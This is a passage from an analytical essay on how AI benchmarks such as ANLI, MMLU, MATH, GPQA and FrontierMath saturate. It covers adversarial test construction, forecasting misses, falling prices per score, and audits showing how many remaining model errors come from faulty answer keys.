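After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on them. The latest results come from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested models without fine-tuning. GPT-4o averaged 71.4% over the three rounds, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2%, and Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, 77.9%. The paper tested Grok on only the first 400 questions of each task, so its lead over Qwen may be luck.

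That is slow progress for this record, and ANLI is the best case here for the time version of the claim. But it isn't evidence about the last 5%, since no ANLI score in this record is near 95%. It is also unclear how high ANLI scores can go. The nearest thing to a human score is how often the checkers agreed with the writer's label, which was 84% to 86% of the time. Agreement was about the same on MNLI, where fine-tuned models have passed 91%, so 85% is probably not the limit.

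The gains on ANLI look fairly genuine. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, the systems that answer without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. A model that can still answer without the nouns is probably relying on superficial clues, and ANLI has fewer of these. Memorisation also seems unlikely to explain the gains. In the public training data of one model family, the researchers found many of ANLI's source passages but only 1% to 4% of its longer statements.

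Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% on MNLI and higher on ANLI, although MNLI is supposed to be the easier test. A fine-tuned RoBERTa gets 87.8% on MNLI. I suspect Grok loses points there because it hasn't learned the labelling conventions that RoBERTa learned from the training examples. If so, what made ANLI hard for the models of 2019 is no longer the main difficulty for a model that reasons.

Progress has not depended only on very large models. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion parameters on ANLI's text. The model beat RoBERTa's published scores on the second and third rounds by at least eight points.

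### Why a low score can mislead

A model's score on such a test depends partly on whose mistakes the test contains. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if a model ever makes mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Someone could build the same kind of test for a careful person who sometimes disagrees with the majority label. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

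ANLI's results show that choosing questions a model got wrong can change how it ranks against other models. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa and XLNet on the same data. RoBERTa did better on MNLI, and beat XLNet by six points on the round built from questions BERT got wrong. On the two rounds built from questions RoBERTa got wrong, it lost to XLNet by two and four points.

Comparing several models on the same questions that older models got wrong is more informative. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to passages from SQuAD, a test in which models answer questions about Wikipedia text. If a passage gives the year a bridge opened in one city, the added sentence might give the year another bridge opened elsewhere. Bowman compiled later results on their two attack sets, AddSent and AddOneSent. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words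 with the correct answer.

| Model | Standard SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Standard scores rose by eight points, while scores on the attack sets, AddSent and AddOneSent, rose by 30 and 27. The attack sets had more room for improvement, which explains part of the difference. But their shortfall from 100 also fell by a larger proportion, 49% on AddSent and 54% on AddOneSent, compared with 42% on standard SQuAD. If the distracting sentences had exposed an ability that these models could not acquire, the attack scores should have risen less than the standard scores.

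Someone who read only the 2017 result would have missed this, and many researchers apparently did. Bowman complains that papers kept citing that result as a fact about current systems. In a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models still did substantially worse on adversarial question answering, including Jia and Liang's kind, than on ordinary question answering.

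### Would a fresh search find new failures?

A good objection to all these rising scores is that a fixed set of BERT's mistakes is adversarial to BERT but not to a model from 2026. Julian Michael of the SuperGLUE team raised this with Finnveden in 2020, when they discussed GPT-3's near-chance score on ANLI. Michael noted that even ANLI was not a true adversarial test of GPT-3, because nobody had searched for GPT-3's own mistakes, and that such a search might erase what little progress it had made.

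HellaSwag is strong evidence for the objection. BERT had almost matched people on SWAG, but on a new set of questions in the same format, selected because models got them wrong, it scored 47.3% while people scored 95.6%. Zellers and colleagues recommended repeating the search for such questions whenever a model solves the test, and counting the underlying task as solved only when the search no longer finds questions that models get wrong.

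Finnveden replied that people and models are built so differently that each will always be worse than the other at something. So by the time no one can find a question that people get right and a model gets wrong, the model will be far better than people at most things. Finnveden compared this to chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s but would have needed at least 20 more years to pass a test that required them to beat people in every situation. Finnveden also suspected that enough rounds of ANLI would produce questions that rarely come up in normal use.

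The three rounds of ANLI give this reply some support. The share of workers' statements that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% on Wikipedia passages in the third. Failures became harder to find, even for workers who got a bonus for finding them, but workers still found some in every round.

Some of the later questions are also strange. One passage says that Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the statement says that he gave "some" of it. The answer key lists the statement as definitely incorrect, even though someone who gave all of it also gave some. Few jobs seem likely to depend on this distinction. The lamppost question is different, because a model that doesn't assume lampposts stay put could also make mistakes in ordinary situations.

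Nobody has measured how often questions like ANLI's occur in practice, so Finnveden's suspicion remains a guess. Someone who wants help with typical questions can ignore a failure that takes a motivated person several attempts to find, but a company that offers the same model to millions of customers can't, because some of them will be trying to find such failures.

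## MMLU, MATH, GPQA and FrontierMath: harder tests and the forecasts made for them

Another way to build a lasting benchmark is to fill it with questions that most people can't answer. MMLU, MATH, GPQA and FrontierMath do this with exam questions, contest mathematics and research problems. The best scores on all four have passed 90%. The last points came slowly on MMLU and GPQA but quickly on MATH and on the hardest part of FrontierMath. Most forecasters underestimated progress on these tests.

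### What the tests ask

MMLU, released in September 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Many of the questions come from practice papers for American exams. In one physics question, someone throws a ball downwards, and the model must give the ball's acceleration just after it leaves the hand. The answer is 9.8 m/s², the same as for a dropped ball. Guessing scores 25%. Most models of the time did little better, but GPT-3 scored 44%. The blog Planned Obsolescence puts expert level at 89.8%, which corresponds to the 95th percentile of people taking each exam.

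MATH followed in early 2021. Its problems come from contests for the best high school mathematicians in the United States, and the model has to produce the answer itself. In an easy one, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must count the different pairs he could choose. The answer is seven. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, and the best model scored about 7%. The MATH paper reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and forecast that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale.

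GPQA, released in late 2023, contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In one chemistry question, two compounds react, and the model must work out how many isomers (molecules with the same atoms joined differently) the final product contains. Experts tested one another's questions, and those from other fields scored 34% even with web access. GPT-4 scored 39%. Developers now mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders did not.

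In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of 300 unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. One of the public samples uses a sequence in which each number is calculated from the previous four. The task is to find the smallest prime p of a certain form for which close positions in the sequence always hold close values, where two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

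In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, to FrontierMath. Professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent weeks on a small piece of research, then condensed it into a question whose answer a computer could check. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best early score, 6.3%. That is three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private.

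### The forecasts for MMLU and MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted what the best scores would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They shared a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark.

| Test | Best score, August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score, June 2022 |
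| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |

Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, they had thought a score above 20% by 2022 was extremely unlikely, and they did not expect 52% until 2025.

Other forecasts were no more accurate. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and found their forecast for 2025 surprisingly high. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record. The score models reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

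Google published the 50.3% MATH score, from a model named Minerva, on the day the forecasting question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake on MATH was therefore that they gave almost no probability to a sudden jump, while on MMLU progress was faster than they expected.

The next round of forecasts, made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023, was more accurate. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several of them with the scores models actually reached, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecast, so he slightly overestimated the MATH score and underestimated the MMLU score. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but were wrong on MMLU again, with a median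 of around 72.5% and a range that ended well below the actual score.

In another 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records at first gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They had apparently missed Minerva's result, which was already above 50%. After discussion, the tournament's AI experts forecast a median score of 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 94.8% on a 500-question sample of MATH, just below the experts' 95th percentile. Steinhardt's forecast had allowed for higher scores, with a 95th percentile of 97.5%.

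Most of these misses were near the start or in the middle of the curve. Forecasters underestimated the climb from 44% to 67.5% and then to 86.4% on MMLU, and from 7% to 50% on MATH. The forecast that gave a model an 85% chance of reaching 90 on SuperGLUE overestimated progress, and it concerned the last few points below the human score.

Forecasters may have made both errors because they expected the recent pace to continue. SuperGLUE scores were rising quickly when Metaculus asked about them, while MATH scores had barely moved. That expectation would make forecasters too pessimistic at the bottom of an S-curve and too optimistic near the top. But these are only a few forecasts, many by overlapping groups. The 2024 MATH forecast also doesn't fit, because the experts expected too little progress even near the top.

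### How reasoning changed the curves

Minerva's jump came partly from writing out its working before it answered. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so if it must give the answer immediately, a long problem gets little more calculation than a short one. Writing out the steps first lets it do more calculation and use earlier results in later steps. Minerva had also trained further on a large amount of mathematical text.

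Minerva also answered each question many times and took the most common answer. On a single attempt, it solved only about a third of the MATH problems. If a model finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of them, the right answer will nearly always win the vote, given enough attempts. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most of its attempts, because that mistake will win.

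Google got a higher score by training a second model to choose among the attempts. In May 2024 it reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics scored 80.6% on MATH with one attempt and 91.1% when the second model chose from 256. A similar method had raised OpenAI's MATH score by about ten points in 2023, but Steinhardt excluded that result because OpenAI had used data that the forecasting rules didn't allow.

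OpenAI trained o1 itself to reason for longer. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Such a model learns to break a problem into parts, check its work and abandon approaches that fail. On the same 500 MATH questions, OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o, scored 60.3% and o1 scored 94.8%.

Progress on GPQA also sped up. In Epoch AI's figures for GPQA Diamond, scores rose 14 points in 13 months, from 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 to 49% for GPT-4o in August 2024. They then rose 38 points in 11 months, to 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI finds the same change in its capabilities index, which combines many tests. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

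Reasoning made much less difference on MMLU, where models had less left to gain. Many of its questions also depend on knowing a fact, and longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Reasoning still helped a little. In December 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra considered 32 chains of reasoning for each question and became the first model to score 90% on MMLU. When it answered in the usual way, after seeing five examples, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

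It is hard to justify fitting a single smooth curve to these results. A curve fitted to models that answered immediately would have badly underestimated the scores of models trained to reason, as Caballero's point about breaks in scaling curves would suggest.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" was partly right that progress would require new methods. But it said this when models scored 7%, so it wasn't making a prediction about the last 5%. GPT-4o still missed 40% of the questions in OpenAI's comparison, and reasoning training removed most of those errors at once. More of the same kind of training then took models from 95% to about 98%. MATH therefore supports the idea that models lacked an important ability at mid-range scores, but gives little support to the capability version of the last-5% claim.

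### How long the last points took

The table gives the first score that developers or researchers reported above each level. It includes scores from repeated attempts but leaves out MATH scores that relied on running code, such as the 84.3% that GPT-4 reached with a code interpreter in August 2023. The contests behind MATH ban calculators, and a short program can solve many of their problems by trying every possible answer.

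| Test | Above 50% | Above 80% | Above 90% | Latest score found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 60%, Gopher, December 2021 | 86.4%, GPT-4, March 2023 | 90.0%, Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 93%, o3, April 2025 |
| MATH | 50.3%, Minerva, June 2022 | 80.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 91.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 98%, o3, April 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50%, Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 88%, o3, December 2024 | 92%, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 94%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
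| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Between March and June 2026 | 88%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 90.2%, Claude Fable 5, by September 2026 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Developers of newer models seldom report MMLU or MATH scores, so current models may do better than the table suggests. The 50% for Claude 3 Opus is Anthropic's figure, and Epoch AI measured 47%. The dates give these intervals:

| Test | Months from 50% to 80% | Months from 80% to 90% | Months from 90% to latest score |
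| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 15 | 9 | 16, for 3 points |
| MATH | 23 | under 1 | 11, for 7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 11 | 3, for 2 points |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | under 3 | under 3 | under 3, for 7 points |

Progress slowed most clearly on MMLU. The error rate fell from 40% to 13.6% in 15 months, halving about every ten months. The next halving, to about 7%, took 25 months. The time version of the claim predicts this slowdown, but one audit found faults in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions, so most of the remaining errors could be mistakes in the answer key.

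On MATH, by contrast, the error rate halved faster as it got lower. It fell from 49.7% to 30.4% in the 11 months after Minerva, a halving time of more than 15 months. Over the next year it halved about every seven months. From May 2024 to April 2025 it fell from 8.9% to roughly 2%, halving about every five months. By either measure of the time version, the last few points on MATH came faster than the ones before.

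There are two reasons to be cautious about the later MATH scores. They come from the 500-question sample, on which going from 95% to 98% means about 15 more correct answers. MATH's problems and solutions have also been public since 2021, so models may have seen some of them in training. That could explain part of the high scores, but it doesn't easily explain why o1 did so much better than GPT-4o, since OpenAI had trained both on similar public text.

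GPQA Diamond is a more ordinary case of a slow finish. The error rate fell from 50% to 12% in nine months, about two halvings, and then took 14 months to halve again. *The Declining Cost of Intelligence* (Foà, Premoli and Bertolotti, 2026) examined 209 models released between 2023 and April 2026. It found that GPQA scores rose logarithmically over time, so later gains took longer than earlier ones, and that the best models were close to saturation.

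Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after its release. He considers that a long time for a test made before anyone expected today's reasoning models. By contrast, he says o1 saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests as soon as it came out. Many rounds of expert checking made GPQA expensive but probably helped it last.

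### FrontierMath's Tier 4 and its revised answers

Tier 4 of FrontierMath is the hardest of these tests, and scores on it rose the fastest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in October 2025, solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4 and 50% of the easier Tiers 1 to 3 in March 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1 to 3.

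Between March and June, however, the test had changed. OpenAI had found more mistakes in FrontierMath than expected, and Epoch AI began an audit. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, then asked mathematicians to review them one by one. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI reports correcting 123 problems and removing 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and correcting 12 and removing 7 in Tier 4. Together these make up 42% of the original 350 problems.

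The old version's noise ceiling may therefore have been very low. If every mistake made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on Tier 4 and 57% on Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 would then have been close to the maximum possible score. Some of the mistakes may have left the answer unchanged, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes them as "small but critical" and reports higher scores across the board on the new version.

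Researchers can easily mistake such a ceiling for a limit of the models, as an earlier estimate shows. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled repeated runs to find problems that models could solve at least once. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems, including only one that no other model or run had solved. Some of the unsolved problems surely needed abilities the models lacked, but the later audit suggests that others had the wrong answer in the key.

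The revision of Tier 4 can explain at most 35 points of the 50-point rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's score to Claude Fable 5's 88%, and probably explains fewer. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems, or 38%. On the revised set of 41, it would have scored at most 73%, if it had solved all 12 corrected problems and none of the 7 that Epoch AI removed.

Progress after June is easier to interpret because the problems stayed the same. Claude Fable 5's 88% is 36 of 41 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, gives the same model 90.2%, or 37 of 41. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of 41.

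Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. This is some evidence for the capability version, since the problem seems to have required a kind of argument that earlier models hadn't managed. But a model of the same general kind managed it within three months of the revised test's release.

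These results came much sooner than some mathematicians had expected. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, had thought FrontierMath's original hardest problems might resist AI for several years. Epoch AI's website had also suggested, as henry points out, that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades, but models solved all of them in 14 months.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, which could have helped its models. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have. A leak would have produced the reverse, though Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 also scored high, and its developer didn't have that access. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the ones OpenAI hadn't seen.

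Models still fail on some problems in research mathematics, despite near-perfect scores on Tier 4. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Difficulty rose steeply between Tier 4 and this test, rather than within the last 5% of Tier 4.

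### What a fixed score costs

On MATH, Google's method of choosing from many attempts needed 256 times as many attempts to cut the error rate by a little more than half, from 19.4% to 8.9%. Four months later, o1 made fewer errors with a single, longer attempt. So later gains can require much more computation with one method until a better method arrives.

Prices have followed a similar pattern over time. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) calculates the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that the price of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model from the o3 series.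 Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

Suppose the last points on a test cost 100 times as much per question as the earlier ones. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the last points will fall to the earlier ones' original cost in about 22 months. The cost version could therefore be clearly true at any given moment, even though a company that waited two years would hardly notice it.

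The price falls fastest just after models first reach a score. Roodman and Bye estimate that it drops by 66% a quarter at that point, compared with 32% two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins, and some of the high initial price of the last points was profit rather than computing cost.

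But these are prices for using a model that someone has already paid to develop. They leave out the cost of training the first model to reach a score, which is a large part of what the cost version is about. The falling price for 75% on GPQA is therefore good evidence that high scores don't stay expensive, but it provides little evidence of how much it cost to reach them first.

The newest scores seem to be getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold a year, partly because of reasoning. This supports the weaker form of the cost version, at least for the cost of answering questions. FrontierMath's rules allow a model up to a million tokens on a single problem, whereas a model that answers an MMLU question directly needs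 only one letter.

Estimates of how fast the price falls also depend heavily on what researchers count. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted prices across the whole market for model quality and found that they fell by about half each year, far less than 13-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether, because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. Roodman and Bye looked only for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, so their figure applies to a buyer who keeps switching to cheaper models. Someone who always buys the newest reasoning model may save nothing.

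## What the remaining wrong answers are: audits of benchmark labels

When models stall at 93% on a test, the remaining questions may be too hard for them, or the models may be right and the answer key wrong. The leaderboard score is the same in both cases, but an audit can distinguish them. Experts answer the questions again, correct the key, remove questions that have no single right answer, and rescore the models on the rest. If most of the models' errors disappear, the test was the main problem, though any errors that remain are the models' mistakes.

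Rechecking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so many auditors let models pick out the suspicious ones, and this affects what they find.

### Using models to find wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels of ten widely used test sets: six of images, three of text and one of audio. They had a model predict each example's label without having seen it, and used the predictions to estimate how many examples annotators had mislabeled, such as positive film reviews marked as negative. They then flagged that number of examples, starting with those where the model most clearly favored another label. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample in the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

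On average across the ten sets, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, and the overall error rate was at least 3.3%. Among the text sets, the error rate was 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. These figures are minimums because the crowdworkers saw only flagged examples. When experts also examined unflagged images from ImageNet, they found faults in 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole test set from 6% to about 20%.

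Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole, but nearly reversed it on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The stronger models had learned to repeat the annotators' systematic mistakes, so some of the points near the top of a leaderboard can come from matching wrong labels.

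Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for wrong keys in the pattern of many models' answers. Stronger models usually match a sound key more often than weaker ones do. If they match it less often, the key is probably wrong. The calculation describes each question with a curve:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1, so the chance of matching the answer key goes from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0, and suspect that the key is wrong if d = 0 fits better.

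They applied this to 114 models' answers on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, working from several strong models' opinions, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious answer keys to be wrong, so a mistake that those models share could count as an error in the key.

Land and Bikel also note that a low d can mean that a question is beyond even the best models. The questions that no model gets right matter most to the last-5% claim, but the models' answers alone can't show whether such a question is hard or its key is wrong. Agreement among models doesn't show which is the case either. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports checking three suspicious GPQA Diamond questions by hand and finding independent support for a wrong key in only one.

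### Two audits of MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts checked questions chosen at random rather than by models, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They looked up the original source where they could, and decided whether each question was clearly worded, had exactly one right option, and had that option listed in the answer key. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions had a fault. Some of the worst subjects have few questions in MMLU, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.5%.

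In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. The answer marked correct for one question is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. A formal logic question lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, though the two mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it.

Rescoring the models on only the sound questions changed their scores more in some subjects than in others. In virology, the scores of ten leading models rose from 55–60% to 86–93%, so most of their apparent weakness there came from faulty questions. In college chemistry, where more than a fifth of the questions were faulty, scores rose only from 53–65% to 64–76%, so the models of 2024 did struggle with the subject itself.

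Gema and colleagues also stress that the errors change rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to first among the ten models they rescored. They report a rise from 16th, which overstates the change because that rank comes from a longer list of models. Only 43 virology questions were sound, so the difference between scores of 86% and 93% is three questions.

A newer audit found far fewer wrong keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released on 1 December 2026. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases.

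Those 63 keys are only 1.2% of the questions. A search that starts from the models' shared answers will miss vague questions on which the models match the key or disagree with each other. The 6.5% includes both kinds. If both samples are typical of MMLU, a perfect model would score between 93.5% and 98.8%. This range is too wide to determine how much of MMLU's slowdown near 93% was due to the key.

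### Real mistakes on cleaned tests

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, asked whether the remaining errors on older, nearly solved tests came from flaws in the tests. They gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked information or had several reasonable answers. In one removed question, a farmer has ten stalls at the start of the problem and twenty by the end. They called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

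The table shows the average number of errors per model on four of the benchmarks. SVAMP and GSM8K consist of school arithmetic word problems.

| Test | Questions | Faulty | Errors before cleaning | Errors after | Share of errors due to the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
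| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On most of the benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues took from human-written sources, flaws in the test caused more than half of the errors. But nearly every model also made real mistakes on nearly every benchmark. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which "turned out to be a bad idea, because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee.

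Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it did this about 20% of the time. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models gave the first one more than 85% of the time.

The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones already made fewer of these mistakes. On high school maths questions from MMLU, where flaws in the test caused only 5% of the errors, GPT-4o got about 20 of 268 cleaned questions wrong, and o1 got one or two wrong. As on MATH, training a model to reason removed most of the real errors in one step. Errors fell less on Winograd, from 10 or 12 to between 5 and 8.

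Models can match the answer key even on faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues removed or relabelled 27 GSM8K questions, 9% of their sample, though their text gives the figure as 5%. Cleaning the test eliminated only about five errors per model, so the models must have matched the key on roughly four-fifths of the faulty questions. The intended answer is often obvious despite a wording error, but models may also have memorised some answers.

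### Harder tests, worse keys

The newest and hardest tests seem to have less reliable answer keys than school-level tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, chosen to be hard for leading models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked these questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by their own experts. They kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

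One question concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. If both are the same model, the acceptance rate should be exactly 1, but the original answer was "less than 1" because of small numerical differences between routines on a graphics chip.

After the revision, Gemini 3 Pro's overall score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 40% to 48%. Its score on the questions whose wording or answer had changed rose from 19% to 49%. These had looked like some of the hardest questions, but once corrected they were about average in difficulty. The auditors used models' solutions as evidence, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers that models give. More than a quarter of the questions remain unsettled, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

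A spot check can miss many of a benchmark's errors, as it did with FrontierMath. When mathematicians reviewed a random sample of its problems a second time for Epoch AI, they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the revision a month later covered 42%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) similarly estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken.

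A medical audit from November 2026 found that errors in the answer key explained a much smaller share of the models' wrong answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 multiple-choice questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 that all twelve had got right. The researchers mixed the groups and hid the models' answers. Claude flagged 136 questions, and 125 of those flags were upheld after a second reviewer was assigned to defend the published key.

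Removing those 125 questions raised each model's score by only two to three points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's error rate, for instance, fell from 13.2% to 10.4%. Of the 60 surviving flags on questions where the leading models had disagreed, only 4 were for plainly wrong answer keys, and 39 were for ambiguous questions.

The audit also helps show how far to trust models when they agree. At least eight models gave the same answer on 94 of the questions that every model missed. The audit upheld the flag on 59 of these. On the other 35, the models had apparently made the same mistake. A model made these verdicts, so clinicians still need to review them.

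### When careful readers disagree

Even experts can't give a single right answer to some questions. Julian Michael argued in the 2020 discussion with Finnveden that the human score on SuperGLUE, which models passed before stalling near 91, marks such a noise ceiling. Annotators judged short texts without context or a practical purpose that would favour one reading. They agreed on the clear cases but understood the text or the instructions differently on unusual cases that take careful thought.

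People can therefore lose points for sensible answers. A model can match their score by picking any plausible label without noticing what makes the case unclear. Michael concluded that a model that matches people on such a test isn't necessarily reliable, because the people weren't reliable either.

Studies of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, support this. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Zhang and de Marneffe, and Jiang and de Marneffe, who found disagreements between annotators that came from ambiguous sentences and vague guidelines as well as carelessness. In one RTE question, the first sentence states that very few women sit in parliament in most Pacific countries, and the second is "Women are poorly represented in parliament". The correct answer is listed as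 yes, the second follows from the first, but a reader who takes the second sentence to be about the whole world would answer no.

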